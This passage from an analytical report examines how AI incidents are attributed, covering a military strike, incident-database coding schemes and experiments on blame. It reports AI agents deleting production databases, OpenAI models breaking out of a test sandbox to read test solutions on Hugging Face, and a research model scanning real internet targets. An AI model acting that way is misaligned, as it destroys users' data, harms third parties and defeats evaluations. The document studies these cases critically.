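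Conversely, people can blame a machine for an organisation's failures, so that nobody has to resign. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) warned in April that it would be tempting to blame the technology for Minab. She thought the fault lay in how the Pentagon chose targets, and pointed out that it had scrapped policies and posts meant to prevent such errors.

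For the strike as a whole, the evidence better fits the reverse error, blaming AI for the operator's failures. The stale record, ignored warnings and missing reviewers were failures of the operator, and "Pentagon Blames AI" hides them. The Pentagon does not seem to have planned this simplification. By 11 March its officials were telling reporters that technology was probably not the cause, and the simplification came mostly from critics of the government. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, had already said in April that the system "directly contributed" to a lethal strike.

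Elish's idea fits one small part of the story quite well. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing the school or failing to add it to the targeting database. But at least one analyst had noticed the changes and written them down, and the databases did not pass on those remarks. Blaming "the analysts" would hold that person responsible for an infrastructure fault. The idea would fit the strike as a whole if Maven had malfunctioned and the military had then blamed the officer at the screen, but no public account describes that.

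The verdict "humans, not AI" is also too simple, because software can work as designed and still encourage people to check less. On present evidence, the operator's failures explain most of what went wrong, Maven is a plausible contributing factor, and too little is known yet to say whether Claude contributed.

### "A human made the final decision"

People with very different interests have said that humans make the final decisions. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*). Amodei said much the same in June. On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision about Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab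 Strike* (2026).

They are probably right, but human approval explains little. If Cooper's rule held, humans also approved the other strikes that day, including those that hit real military sites. The Minab strike differed because of the old record and whatever stopped people from noticing that it was old. Maven's involvement alone cannot explain why this target was wrong either, because Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

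The approval was presumably still a but-for cause, since a refusal would have stopped the missiles. How much it explains depends on what the approver could see. If the screen showed only "Revolutionary Guard facility", a careful officer with two minutes might have approved the strike, and the search for the cause would have to move back to the people who wrote the record and set the pace. If the screen also showed the date of the last check, or a note about a new wall and a separate entrance, approving the strike without asking questions would have been a serious fault in itself. A human makes the final decision in both cases. In law, too, an approval based on false information may not break the causal chain from the earlier mistakes.

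Assigning a cause was also difficult in 1988, after the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Nobody disputes that a human gave the order to fire, but explanations of the error differ. O'Connor writes that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof attributes the event largely to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions. By her account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contrary data.

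## How incident databases record causes

People who want to know how AI systems usually fail generally turn to databases, which reduce each incident to a title, a short summary and a few codes that a computer can count. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors turn them into entries. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories and classifies them automatically. Both of these large public databases depend heavily on the press, so a mistake about the cause of an incident can pass from an article into the statistics.

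### From a news story to an entry

Editors of the AI Incident Database follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). When somebody submits an article, an editor first searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it as another "report", and would do the same with a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice. If there is none, the editor opens a new entry if the article describes a specific event with harm or near harm. The harm must also be one that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI, though the AI doesn't have to be the main cause.

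That is the but-for test again, but editors apply it only to the AI. They don't have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the shared password or the missing approval step. They exclude events in which the AI played no causal part, such as the guide's example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data through faults in ordinary access controls. They normally exclude degraded performance too, unless it leads to further harm, so Anthropic's three server faults of 2025 might not qualify. Because editors choose entries this way, every entry has AI among its causes, and the size of the database cannot show that AI is usually the part at fault.

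The editor then writes a title, adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are uncertain. The suggested pattern is a system, developer or deployer followed by what it did. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes PocketOS's database as "Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent". People agree that the database was deleted but dispute how much of the fault lay with Cursor, Railway or PocketOS, which the word "reportedly" does not clarify.

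Four fields record who and what took part. The first names the developer, who built or supplied the AI. The second names the deployer, who chose, ran or authorised it and roughly matches the operator. The third lists the people and organisations that were harmed or nearly harmed, and the fourth lists "implicated systems", which can be products, models, workflows or infrastructure. A scaffold can therefore appear by name, but none of the four fields is meant for a permission or a wrong setting. The public page puts "Alleged" before all these entries, and Atherton and McGregor stress that a title is not a finding of "technical causation". They also warn that a company's incident count does not automatically measure its culpability.

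In the OECD's incident monitor, software writes a summary of the event and answers a fixed question, "Why's our monitor labelling this an incident or hazard?" It also tags the industry, the harm and the AI's task. The PocketOS entry has no tag for the cause, so the cause can appear only in the summary or the answer. But the question is about whether the event fits the OECD's definition of an incident, and an answer written to show that AI was involved will naturally emphasize the AI's role.

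### Three schemes for coding causes

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names three schemes that people have used to code its entries. Of these, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) deals most directly with technical causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor say that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an AI incident, so they use expert knowledge to infer the likely causes.

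An annotator using GMF records the system's goal (such as face recognition), its technology (such as a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models) and its technical failure. Each has a "known" field for labels that almost certainly apply and a "potential" field for labels that probably do. AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows that the annotator can also attach the passage that supports a label and explain the choice. Readers who doubt a label can then check the evidence for it.

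The failures are all technical, though. The most common "known" ones are Generalization Failure, with 68 incidents, and Unsafe Exposure or Access, with 47. The second category's name suggests it could cover an access token with too many permissions or a test environment with open internet access. A manager's decision to switch off an approval step is harder to classify. The scheme is also dated. Its most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74 incidents, while code generation appears as a potential goal in only one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a scheme based on pre-transformer technologies would now class most incidents as "other".

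The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed the second scheme to classify harms. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm must involve someone or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators code each incident independently, and colleagues review their work.

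The main causal field in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* records whether "the technology" can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome". The answer is yes if the technology's behaviour led to the harm and the harm might not have happened had it behaved differently. Here, too, only the AI has to pass a but-for test. Another field records whether anyone designed the system to do harm. A third records its level of autonomy: level 1 if it acted without human oversight at the time, level 2 if a person was watching and could override it, and level 3 if it only advised a person who then chose what to do.

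A misconfiguration could go into CSET's field for abnormal operating conditions, which is "most often blank" according to the field's definition. Four more fields record whether developers or users were testing the system and whether conditions were controlled. Anthropic's security tests might be hard to classify in these fields because they were meant to be isolated but were connected to the internet.

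CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped before reaching that stage, according to its project notes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), had described the scheme as an illustration of what annotation can do, not as a solution to the database's annotation problems.

The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from many sources. Its entity field records whether a human, an AI or something else caused the outcome. Its intent field records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and its timing field records whether it occurred before or after deployment. Under intent, the AI Incident Database lists 507 incidents as unintentional and 362 as intentional.

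"Entity" is defined as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk", which is odd for a database of real events. If every article about an incident presents the agent as the main cause, "AI" is the correct code even if the agent had little to do with it. The definition makes sense for papers about things that might happen, because a researcher sorting them has nothing else to code. The values are also very broad. "AI" covers both the model and the scaffold, and "human" covers an attacker, a careless operator and a developer who rewarded the wrong behaviour. A fault in the infrastructure would presumably go under "other".

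### PocketOS in codes

The PocketOS entry has machine-assigned MIT codes but no GMF or CSET codes. The GMF and CSET rows below therefore show what an annotator might choose under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Codes for PocketOS | Place for the over-powerful token |
|---|---|---|
| The database's own fields | Developers: Cursor, Anysphere, Anthropic. Deployers: PocketOS, Crane. Systems include Claude Opus 4.6 and Railway's API | Only the free-text summary, which mentions it |
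| GMF | Known failure: Unsafe Exposure or Access. Potential failure: perhaps Generalization Failure | The first label |
| CSET | Technology linked to the harm: yes. Designed to harm: no. Autonomy: level 1 or 2 | Abnormal conditions, or the notes |
| MIT | Entity: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: post-deployment. Type of risk: lack of capability or robustness | None |
| OECD | Tags for industry, harm and task; "autonomous decision" in the AI-written explanation | Only the free text, which leaves it out |

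No field names Railway, the company that ran the API. The API itself is on the list of "implicated AI systems", although it is ordinary software. No row has a code for the lack of a delay before deletion, although a delay would have saved the data. Cursor appears twice because the editors listed it as both a developer and a system. Under the guide's current rules, a product belongs only among the systems.

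The CSET row has two possible autonomy levels because Crane did not report whether Cursor was set to wait for approval. A good scheme can at least show that a fact is missing. MIT's fields have no way to record missing information, so the MIT entry looks complete.

MIT's codes are also too general to help with repairs. "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" would apply equally to a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong. The type of risk is more specific, but "lack of capability" poorly describes an agent that found a key in an unrelated file and wrote a working deletion command. "Robustness" is closer, though the agent's real shortcoming was a lack of restraint. A developer who took "lack of capability" literally might respond by making the next model more capable.

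The free text is more informative than the codes. In about 60 words, the database's summary mentions the token, the staging task and the safeguards that Railway added later. Anyone who reads it learns roughly what happened, but counting the codes alone leaves this information out. The entry still has few sources. Three press articles are attached, from Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and a cybersecurity news site. Crane's own post, which blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", is only a link in the editor's notes, and Railway's reply is missing.

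A database should also help people find other cases of the same kind. For this entry, software that compares texts suggested three similar incidents: a video game whose AI made it unbalanced, a 2016 theft of cryptocurrency, and a security robot that, according to the incident's title, ended up in a fountain. None of these involves an agent deleting a database, so an engineer looking for such cases would do better to search by hand.

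### Two deletions with different explanations

The OECD's monitor has entries for both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the course site whose founder let Claude Code destroy its live database. Their AI-written explanations are quite different. The PocketOS entry attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", and its summary adds that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* links the DataTalks.Club loss to the use of the AI and to "the lack of adequate safety measures, such as manual review and backup validation".

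Part of this difference reflects the incidents themselves. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, had asked for a clean-up, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. But PocketOS also lacked safeguards, such as a recent backup outside Railway, so the words about "adequate safety measures" would have applied equally to its case.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the sources. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata (2026), made himself the subject of his title, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and wrote, "This incident was my fault". He called himself "overly reliant" on the agent, and the OECD blames "overreliance" in its summary. Crane, by contrast, wrote in the post's title that an AI agent destroyed the data. Most of that post is about Cursor and Railway, so the OECD's explanation matches the title and the headlines better than it matches Crane's argument.

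An operator who readily takes the blame can distort an incident record as much as one who blames the model, and Grigorev's readiness to do so may have hidden part of what Claude did. By his account, Claude unpacked an archive from his old computer and replaced the current list of cloud resources with an older one that included the live course site. He did not notice the swap, and because of it a command meant for duplicates destroyed the live site. The OECD's entry omits the swap. It also omits his report that Claude had advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, and that he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

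The AI Incident Database instead names the agent in its title for the same event, which begins "Claude Code Agent Reportedly Deleted", although Grigorev accepts fault in one of the two reports attached to the entry. A researcher could therefore count the DataTalks.Club incident as a failure of the agent or of its operator, depending on which database they used.

Two entries are not much evidence about a whole monitor. A better test would be to invent a deletion and write two accounts of it with identical facts, one in which the founder blames himself and one in which he blames the agent. If the OECD's software gave different explanations for the deletion, it would be copying the blame from the source.

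The OECD's software can also assign a cause that the evidence hardly supports. In July 2026 several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases. From a news article, the software produced the entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, which attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". Anthropic, by contrast, took until September and used replays of its own models to conclude that those in its security tests had been misaligned.

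### How the Hugging Face break-in appears

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* summarizes the Hugging Face case without the words "rogue" or "escape". It reports that OpenAI's models "operated beyond the sandbox's intended network boundaries" after finding a flaw in the software store, and allegedly reached Hugging Face and read test solutions. The entry lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and one of the harmed parties. It includes OpenAI's testing infrastructure and Hugging Face's servers among the implicated "AI systems", so it records the infrastructure as part of the AI.

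The entry has grown from four reports, in an earlier version preserved on AI Incident Database's *hugging face* page, to twelve. One addition is the New York Times story that OpenAI ignored employees who had warned about its security. But neither the summary nor the editor's six dated notes mention any decision by OpenAI's staff. The notes begin in early July, so they omit the alert of 27 June. The twelve reports do not include METR's investigation, which is the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to do.

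The editors' rules make this more likely. Atherton and McGregor advise basing an entry on the earliest free report when several are equally good, and changing the summary only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or the AI's involvement. These rules are reasonable for keeping many hundreds of entries stable. But facts about the operator often come out last, as they did here and at Minab, and they rarely change the account of what the AI did. They therefore tend to end up in the attached reports, where people who only count codes won't see them.

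A summary can also omit a cause that was known from the start. Entry 1629 covers the internal research model in Anthropic's security tests. According to the summary on AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page, the model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets "after failing to reach its fictional target", got into a real company's application and stopped when it recognised that the host was real. The summary is accurate but leaves out the configuration error, which Anthropic had disclosed in its first statement. A reader may therefore suppose that the model got onto the internet on its own.

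The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the OECD's automatic system produced at least two. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, attributes the break-in to "the AI system's malfunction during testing". OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, adds four other platforms and identifies the AI system as ChatGPT. Anybody tallying malfunctions would count this one twice and might list the second under the wrong product. The word "malfunction" is also doubtful, because OpenAI had rewarded some similar behaviour in training. It may simply come from the OECD's definition of an incident.

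### When coders agree

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study of whether careful reviewers choose the same codes. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They coded the severity of the harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, MIT's three causal fields, and the type of risk in broad and narrow categories. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements and settled on joint answers. Eight language models then coded the same incidents: four of Anthropic's (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), two of Google's (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

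Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 incidents "AI" and the other ten "human". Even if they handed out those labels at random, they would agree on about 82 incidents. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders actually agree on 88 incidents, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, a much weaker result than 88 per cent agreement suggests. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

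Severity and EU risk level are ordered scales, so MIT used a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Ratings of 1 and 4 for the same harm count nine times as much as ratings of 2 and 3. The reviewers reached 0.31 for severity, which by convention is "fair", and 0.56 for EU risk level, which is "moderate". Their weighted disagreement on severity was 69 per cent of the amount expected by chance.

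The values in the causal fields have no order, so MIT counted exact matches across 30 ratings, three for each incident. Every model matched the joint answers more often than the two reviewers had matched each other, so the reviewers must have disagreed about some of the causal codes, even with only a few values to choose from. MIT found the causal scheme the easiest of the five for the models.

That comparison makes the models look better than they are, however. If a model and both reviewers each get a yes-or-no code right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the reviewers will agree with each other 68 per cent of the time. If discussion always leads the reviewers to the right answer, the model will match their joint answers 80 per cent of the time. The model will therefore appear to do better than the reviewers, even though all three are equally accurate.

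The models did worst on EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the joint answers less than chance would predict. After MIT added clarifications to the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes. But MIT developed the clarifications by studying mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans a larger study and wants to set some incidents aside for checking.

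MIT also intends to update its choice of model and recode the whole database, and Opus 4.6 was one of its two strongest candidates. If MIT chooses it, Opus 4.6 will assign the cause of the PocketOS deletion, which it carried out. Nobody has shown that its coding would be biased in its own favor, but METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. It would therefore be sensible to have a model from another developer code such cases as well.

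A larger study would still measure only whether coders agree, and coders can agree on something false. MIT told the reviewers to ignore anything they already knew and rely only on the attached reports. This is a fair way to compare them with the models, but it means everyone works from the same sources. Tech.co, for example, wrongly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. Two careful coders who had read only that article would agree, incorrectly, that Anthropic supplied the scaffold.

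More articles don't necessarily solve this. The PocketOS entry has three, but at least two of them retell Crane's post, so they are closer to one independent source than to three. Testing the codes against incidents that somebody later investigated properly would be more useful. Coders could code the Hugging Face break-in from July's press reports, then again from the two detailed reports of 26 August. The number of causal codes that changed would give some idea of how far to trust entries for incidents that nobody investigates further.

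### Why the database allows several schemes

The AI Incident Database is designed to accept many reports on the same event and several ways of coding it. McGregor (2021) introduced its first coding scheme in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* and wrote that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth". He argued that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. He also acknowledged the database's biases, since most people who submitted incidents were in the English-speaking world and much of the early data came from people at organisations that belonged to the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database.

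Sidhu and colleagues largely agree. In their view, conflicting definitions of an incident cause problems because legal duties depend on them, but several coding schemes can coexist if they answer different questions, such as why an incident happened and what harm it did. They add that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the full database. That weakens the case for variety, because researchers can compare perspectives only on incidents coded under more than one scheme. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) stresses that the databases differ so much in structure and detail that they are hard to combine, and that some lack the fields a thorough analysis needs.

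PocketOS suggests that the gaps in the schemes matter more than their number. None of the three has a code for a deletion without a delay, as in entry 1469. The database's principles allow such a code. AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires categories that describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". A field for "credentials allowed more than the task needed" would meet that requirement, because it states a cause without saying who is responsible.

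Forms for reporting incidents to an authority cover causes in more detail than the databases do. Sidhu and colleagues compare three. The European Commission's draft has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. CSET proposes detailed technical documentation of the system. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors, has categories for overreliance, misuse and human error, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Entries in the OECD's own incident monitor lack these distinctions, but they are based only on news reports, whereas a company filling in a form knows its own systems.

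Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own reporting form. The reporter first describes what the system did and must "avoid causal explanations" there. Other fields cover the system's autonomy and its connections to outside tools. A later field lets the reporter tick any number of suspected causes: data, model, system, deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context, gaps in governance or policy, external factors, or unknown. Companies can send a first report early and correct it in follow-ups. This option would have been useful to Anthropic, which revised its account of its security tests within six weeks.

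For PocketOS, a candid reporter might tick "model" for the agent's decision, "system" for Cursor, "deployment context" for the token, "organisational context" for the lack of an outside backup and "external factors" for Railway. These ticks are far more informative than "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", but they fill five of the nine boxes and don't show which of the five factors mattered most. The reporter could explain each tick in the form's text box, though the form has no separate place for the evidence behind it or for whether the harm would have happened without that factor. GMF already has a place for evidence, in its supporting passages and its "known" and "potential" labels. Editors of the AI Incident Database already ask whether the harm would have happened without each AI system they admit, and they could ask the same about the token.

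## Experiments on how readers and jurors assign blame

Most people who hear about an AI incident know only what they read in a headline or article, and many database entries rest on the same articles. Critics such as Ahmed say that the usual wording shifts blame away from people, and Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* makes the same complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how grammar might do this. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, so readers may expect of it what they expect of human speakers. Experiments can test whether readers also blame the machine more, or its makers less.

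### How often news writing humanises AI

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with verbs of thinking, such as "knows", "learns" and "understands". The pairings were uncommon, although Mackiewicz and Aune had expected to find humanising language throughout the news (Draisey, 2026, *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*). Some of the pairings were also harmless in context. "AI needs electricity", for example, no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol" does.

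In an earlier study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found a similar pattern in 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to label the role that AI played in each sentence that mentioned it. AI appeared as a thinker or speaker in 3.22 per cent of those sentences before the launch and in 2.33 per cent after it. The share of articles with at least one phrase about risk, harm or a related subject rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

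These counts are weak evidence about incident reports, though. Both teams looked for verbs of thinking or speaking, whereas the PocketOS headlines mostly used verbs of doing, such as "wiped" and "deleted". Ryazanov and colleagues' filter also accepted almost nothing except the bare term "AI", so it would have excluded "an AI agent". Most of the articles in both collections had nothing to do with an accident, and a phrase that is rare in the news as a whole can still be the standard way to report a deleted database. According to SciTechDaily, the Iowa team has suggested studying whether infrequent humanising language has an outsized effect on readers.

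### Two experiments on wording

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tests whether an earlier finding about how grammar affects blame also holds when the subject is a machine. In the earlier research, people read about Mrs Smith, who reached for a napkin and set a tablecloth alight. Readers told that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than readers told that "the candle toppled".

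Petersen and Almor gave students at the University of South Carolina a paragraph about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agentive version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on scales from 1 to 100. The researchers excluded students who did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 122 sets of ratings.

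| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, and the company's is slightly higher under the agentive wording, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But Petersen and Almor found that students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when they read the agentive version, while more experienced students did not. Chance alone would produce an interaction that large about three times in a hundred. Similarly, in an older pair of studies that they cite, factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when the text called it Paul and said it waited "patiently" through the lunch break, but technology students did not.

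Experience mattered far more than the wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60 points, compared with 34 from the most experienced quarter. Even that group were hardly experts, since half of all the students rated their own experience at 10 or below out of 100.

The result for the company is less convincing. Petersen and Almor conclude that the agentive wording led students at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. In their statistical model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience also have opposite signs. That would normally mean the effect weakens or reverses as experience grows, yet they report that it was stronger among more experienced students.

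The two versions also differed in more than grammar. Only the agentive version called the advice an error, while only the other mentioned "the company's data" and said that somebody had designed the chatbot for its task. Both ended with the families preparing a lawsuit against the company, which is quite a strong hint that the company should answer for the harm.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger experiment and found that humanising language had almost no effect. They recruited people in the United States online and gave each of them seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Half of the participants read humanising versions. One of these said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while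 the plain version said "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. For some questions, they read about a small incident, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that the wording had no effect. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. When the researchers pooled the answers for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other.

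Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (37). So the content of a text seems to matter more than its verbs, and Ryazanov and colleagues saw content of this kind growing in the news.

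That check shows that the session could change opinions about AI in general, but nothing in the experiment clearly changed how people ranked responsibility. The alarming articles did not change the rankings of users or developers, and the result for the AI itself was inconclusive. Rankings may be hard to change, because someone who starts out thinking the developer slightly more responsible than the AI, and ends up thinking the developer overwhelmingly more responsible, gives the same ranking both times.

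| | Petersen and Almor | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 122 students at one university | 815 people across the US, 97 of whom read the alarming text |
| Text | One paragraph about a harmful incident | Several pages about a technology |
| What they judged | The incident in the text | Other incidents, and AI in general |
| Measure of responsibility | A separate rating for each party | A ranking of three parties, without ties |

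The two results are compatible, because agentive wording might influence how inexperienced readers judge the event it describes without carrying over to the next event or showing up in an average across all readers. Hou and colleagues would have missed such an effect. It is also possible that the effect Petersen and Almor found is a false positive, since their sample was 122 students.

Neither experiment reproduces the effect of seeing headlines about rogue agents for months. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that gradual exposure might have effects that one session cannot show. Both teams also took care that participants had read and understood the text, whereas many people who see a headline never open the article. Petersen and Almor's students all learned that a company had made Dr. A.I., but someone who saw only the headline "Claude AI agent deletes all company data" would not have learned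 that a company called Railway existed, so they could not blame it. Such omissions may affect blame more than a headline's choice of verb, but neither experiment varied what the text left out.

In a better test, researchers would send two groups daily headlines about the same incidents for several weeks. The grammatical subject of the headlines would be the agent for one group and the companies for the other. At the end, both groups would read a full account of a new incident and divide the blame. If they still divided it the same way, the critics' worry about grammar would look much weaker.

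### When the AI seems to have a mind

Perhaps a verb is too weak to make a machine seem like a person. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used stronger methods. In two of her three studies, some participants read about an AI with a human biography, while others read about the same conduct without the biography. One AI, which decided who got COVID-19 vaccines first, was called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and coffee and owned a dog. Another, which showed violent videos to small children, was called Tony and played the guitar.

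Joo measured mind perception, or how far people credit something with abilities such as planning (agency) and feeling (experience). The biographies raised it only from about 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale. They also raised blame for the AI in both experiments. In her first study, which compared people's existing views and used no biographies, each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI.

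Whether the company received less blame depended on how Joo asked the question. In the first and third studies, participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the parties, and the company's share fell as the AI's rose. In the second, they rated each party separately, and nobody else's blame fell significantly. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic, because people dividing a fixed total can only give the AI more blame by giving someone else less. That doesn't explain why the company's share fell rather than the programmer's, and Joo suggests that a company's role is vaguer. The effects in the third study were weak enough that they would not have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

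In all three studies, the AI received less blame than the human parties did. Joo's descriptions of the AI included personal details, such as a dog or a favourite film, that real news stories don't give. The results are therefore evidence that perceiving a mind in an AI can increase the blame it receives, but weaker evidence that the coverage of PocketOS had this effect.

### Who chose to rob the bank

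Facts about an incident may influence blame more than the way a writer describes them. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, kept the harm constant and varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the means. In their story, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user tells it to get money by breaking into the bank. In another, the user asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the bank. In a third, the user mentions only that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI sets itself the goal of gaining money and influence.

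Carro and Lagnado ran a first study with 50 people and then four more with about 160 each, all in Britain or the United States. Participants rated on separate scales from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. They also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 | 62 | – |
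| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | – |
| *Roles swapped:* the AI orders the hack, Brown does it | 84 | 56 | – |
| *Roles swapped:* the AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | – |
| *Developer added:* Brown orders the hack | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| *Developer added:* the AI chooses hacking | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| *AI split in two:* Brown orders the hack | 89 | Language model 52, agentic tool 57 | – |
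| *AI split in two:* the AI chooses hacking | 25 | Language model 69, agentic tool 78 | – |

Ratings of cause depended most on who chose the crime. People rated Brown as the bigger cause when he chose it, although the AI acted later and did the hacking, and rated the AI as the bigger cause when it made the choice. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Blame ratings followed the same pattern, with Brown at 87 and the AI at 47 when Brown chose the crime, and Brown at 50 and the AI at 74 when the AI chose it.

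When the roles were swapped, people rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI had been in the same role, so they were not simply blaming the machine. Brown got 51 points for making a vague request for money, while the AI got 27 for the same request. For choosing to hack the bank, Brown got 93 and the AI got 80. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, Brown was rated the bigger cause in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little autonomy, but think a man who follows orders could have refused.

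Earlier studies don't agree on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one study of shared driving in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Predicting who will get the blame seems to require first knowing each party's role in the story.

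Participants also did not apply the but-for test as a lawyer would. In the version where Brown only asks for money, his request triggers the hack, so the hack would not have happened that day without him. Yet participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have occurred without him at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 19 without the AI. They may have assumed that another user would eventually have typed something similar, which is reasonable for a system with millions of users.

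These results suggest that readers would blame the agent more for the PocketOS incident than for the one at DataTalks.Club, where the founder had asked for a clean-up. That would be sensible, because the request is a real difference between the two incidents. But readers can only consider the request if they know about it, and an article that leaves it out makes the DataTalks.Club incident look like the PocketOS one.

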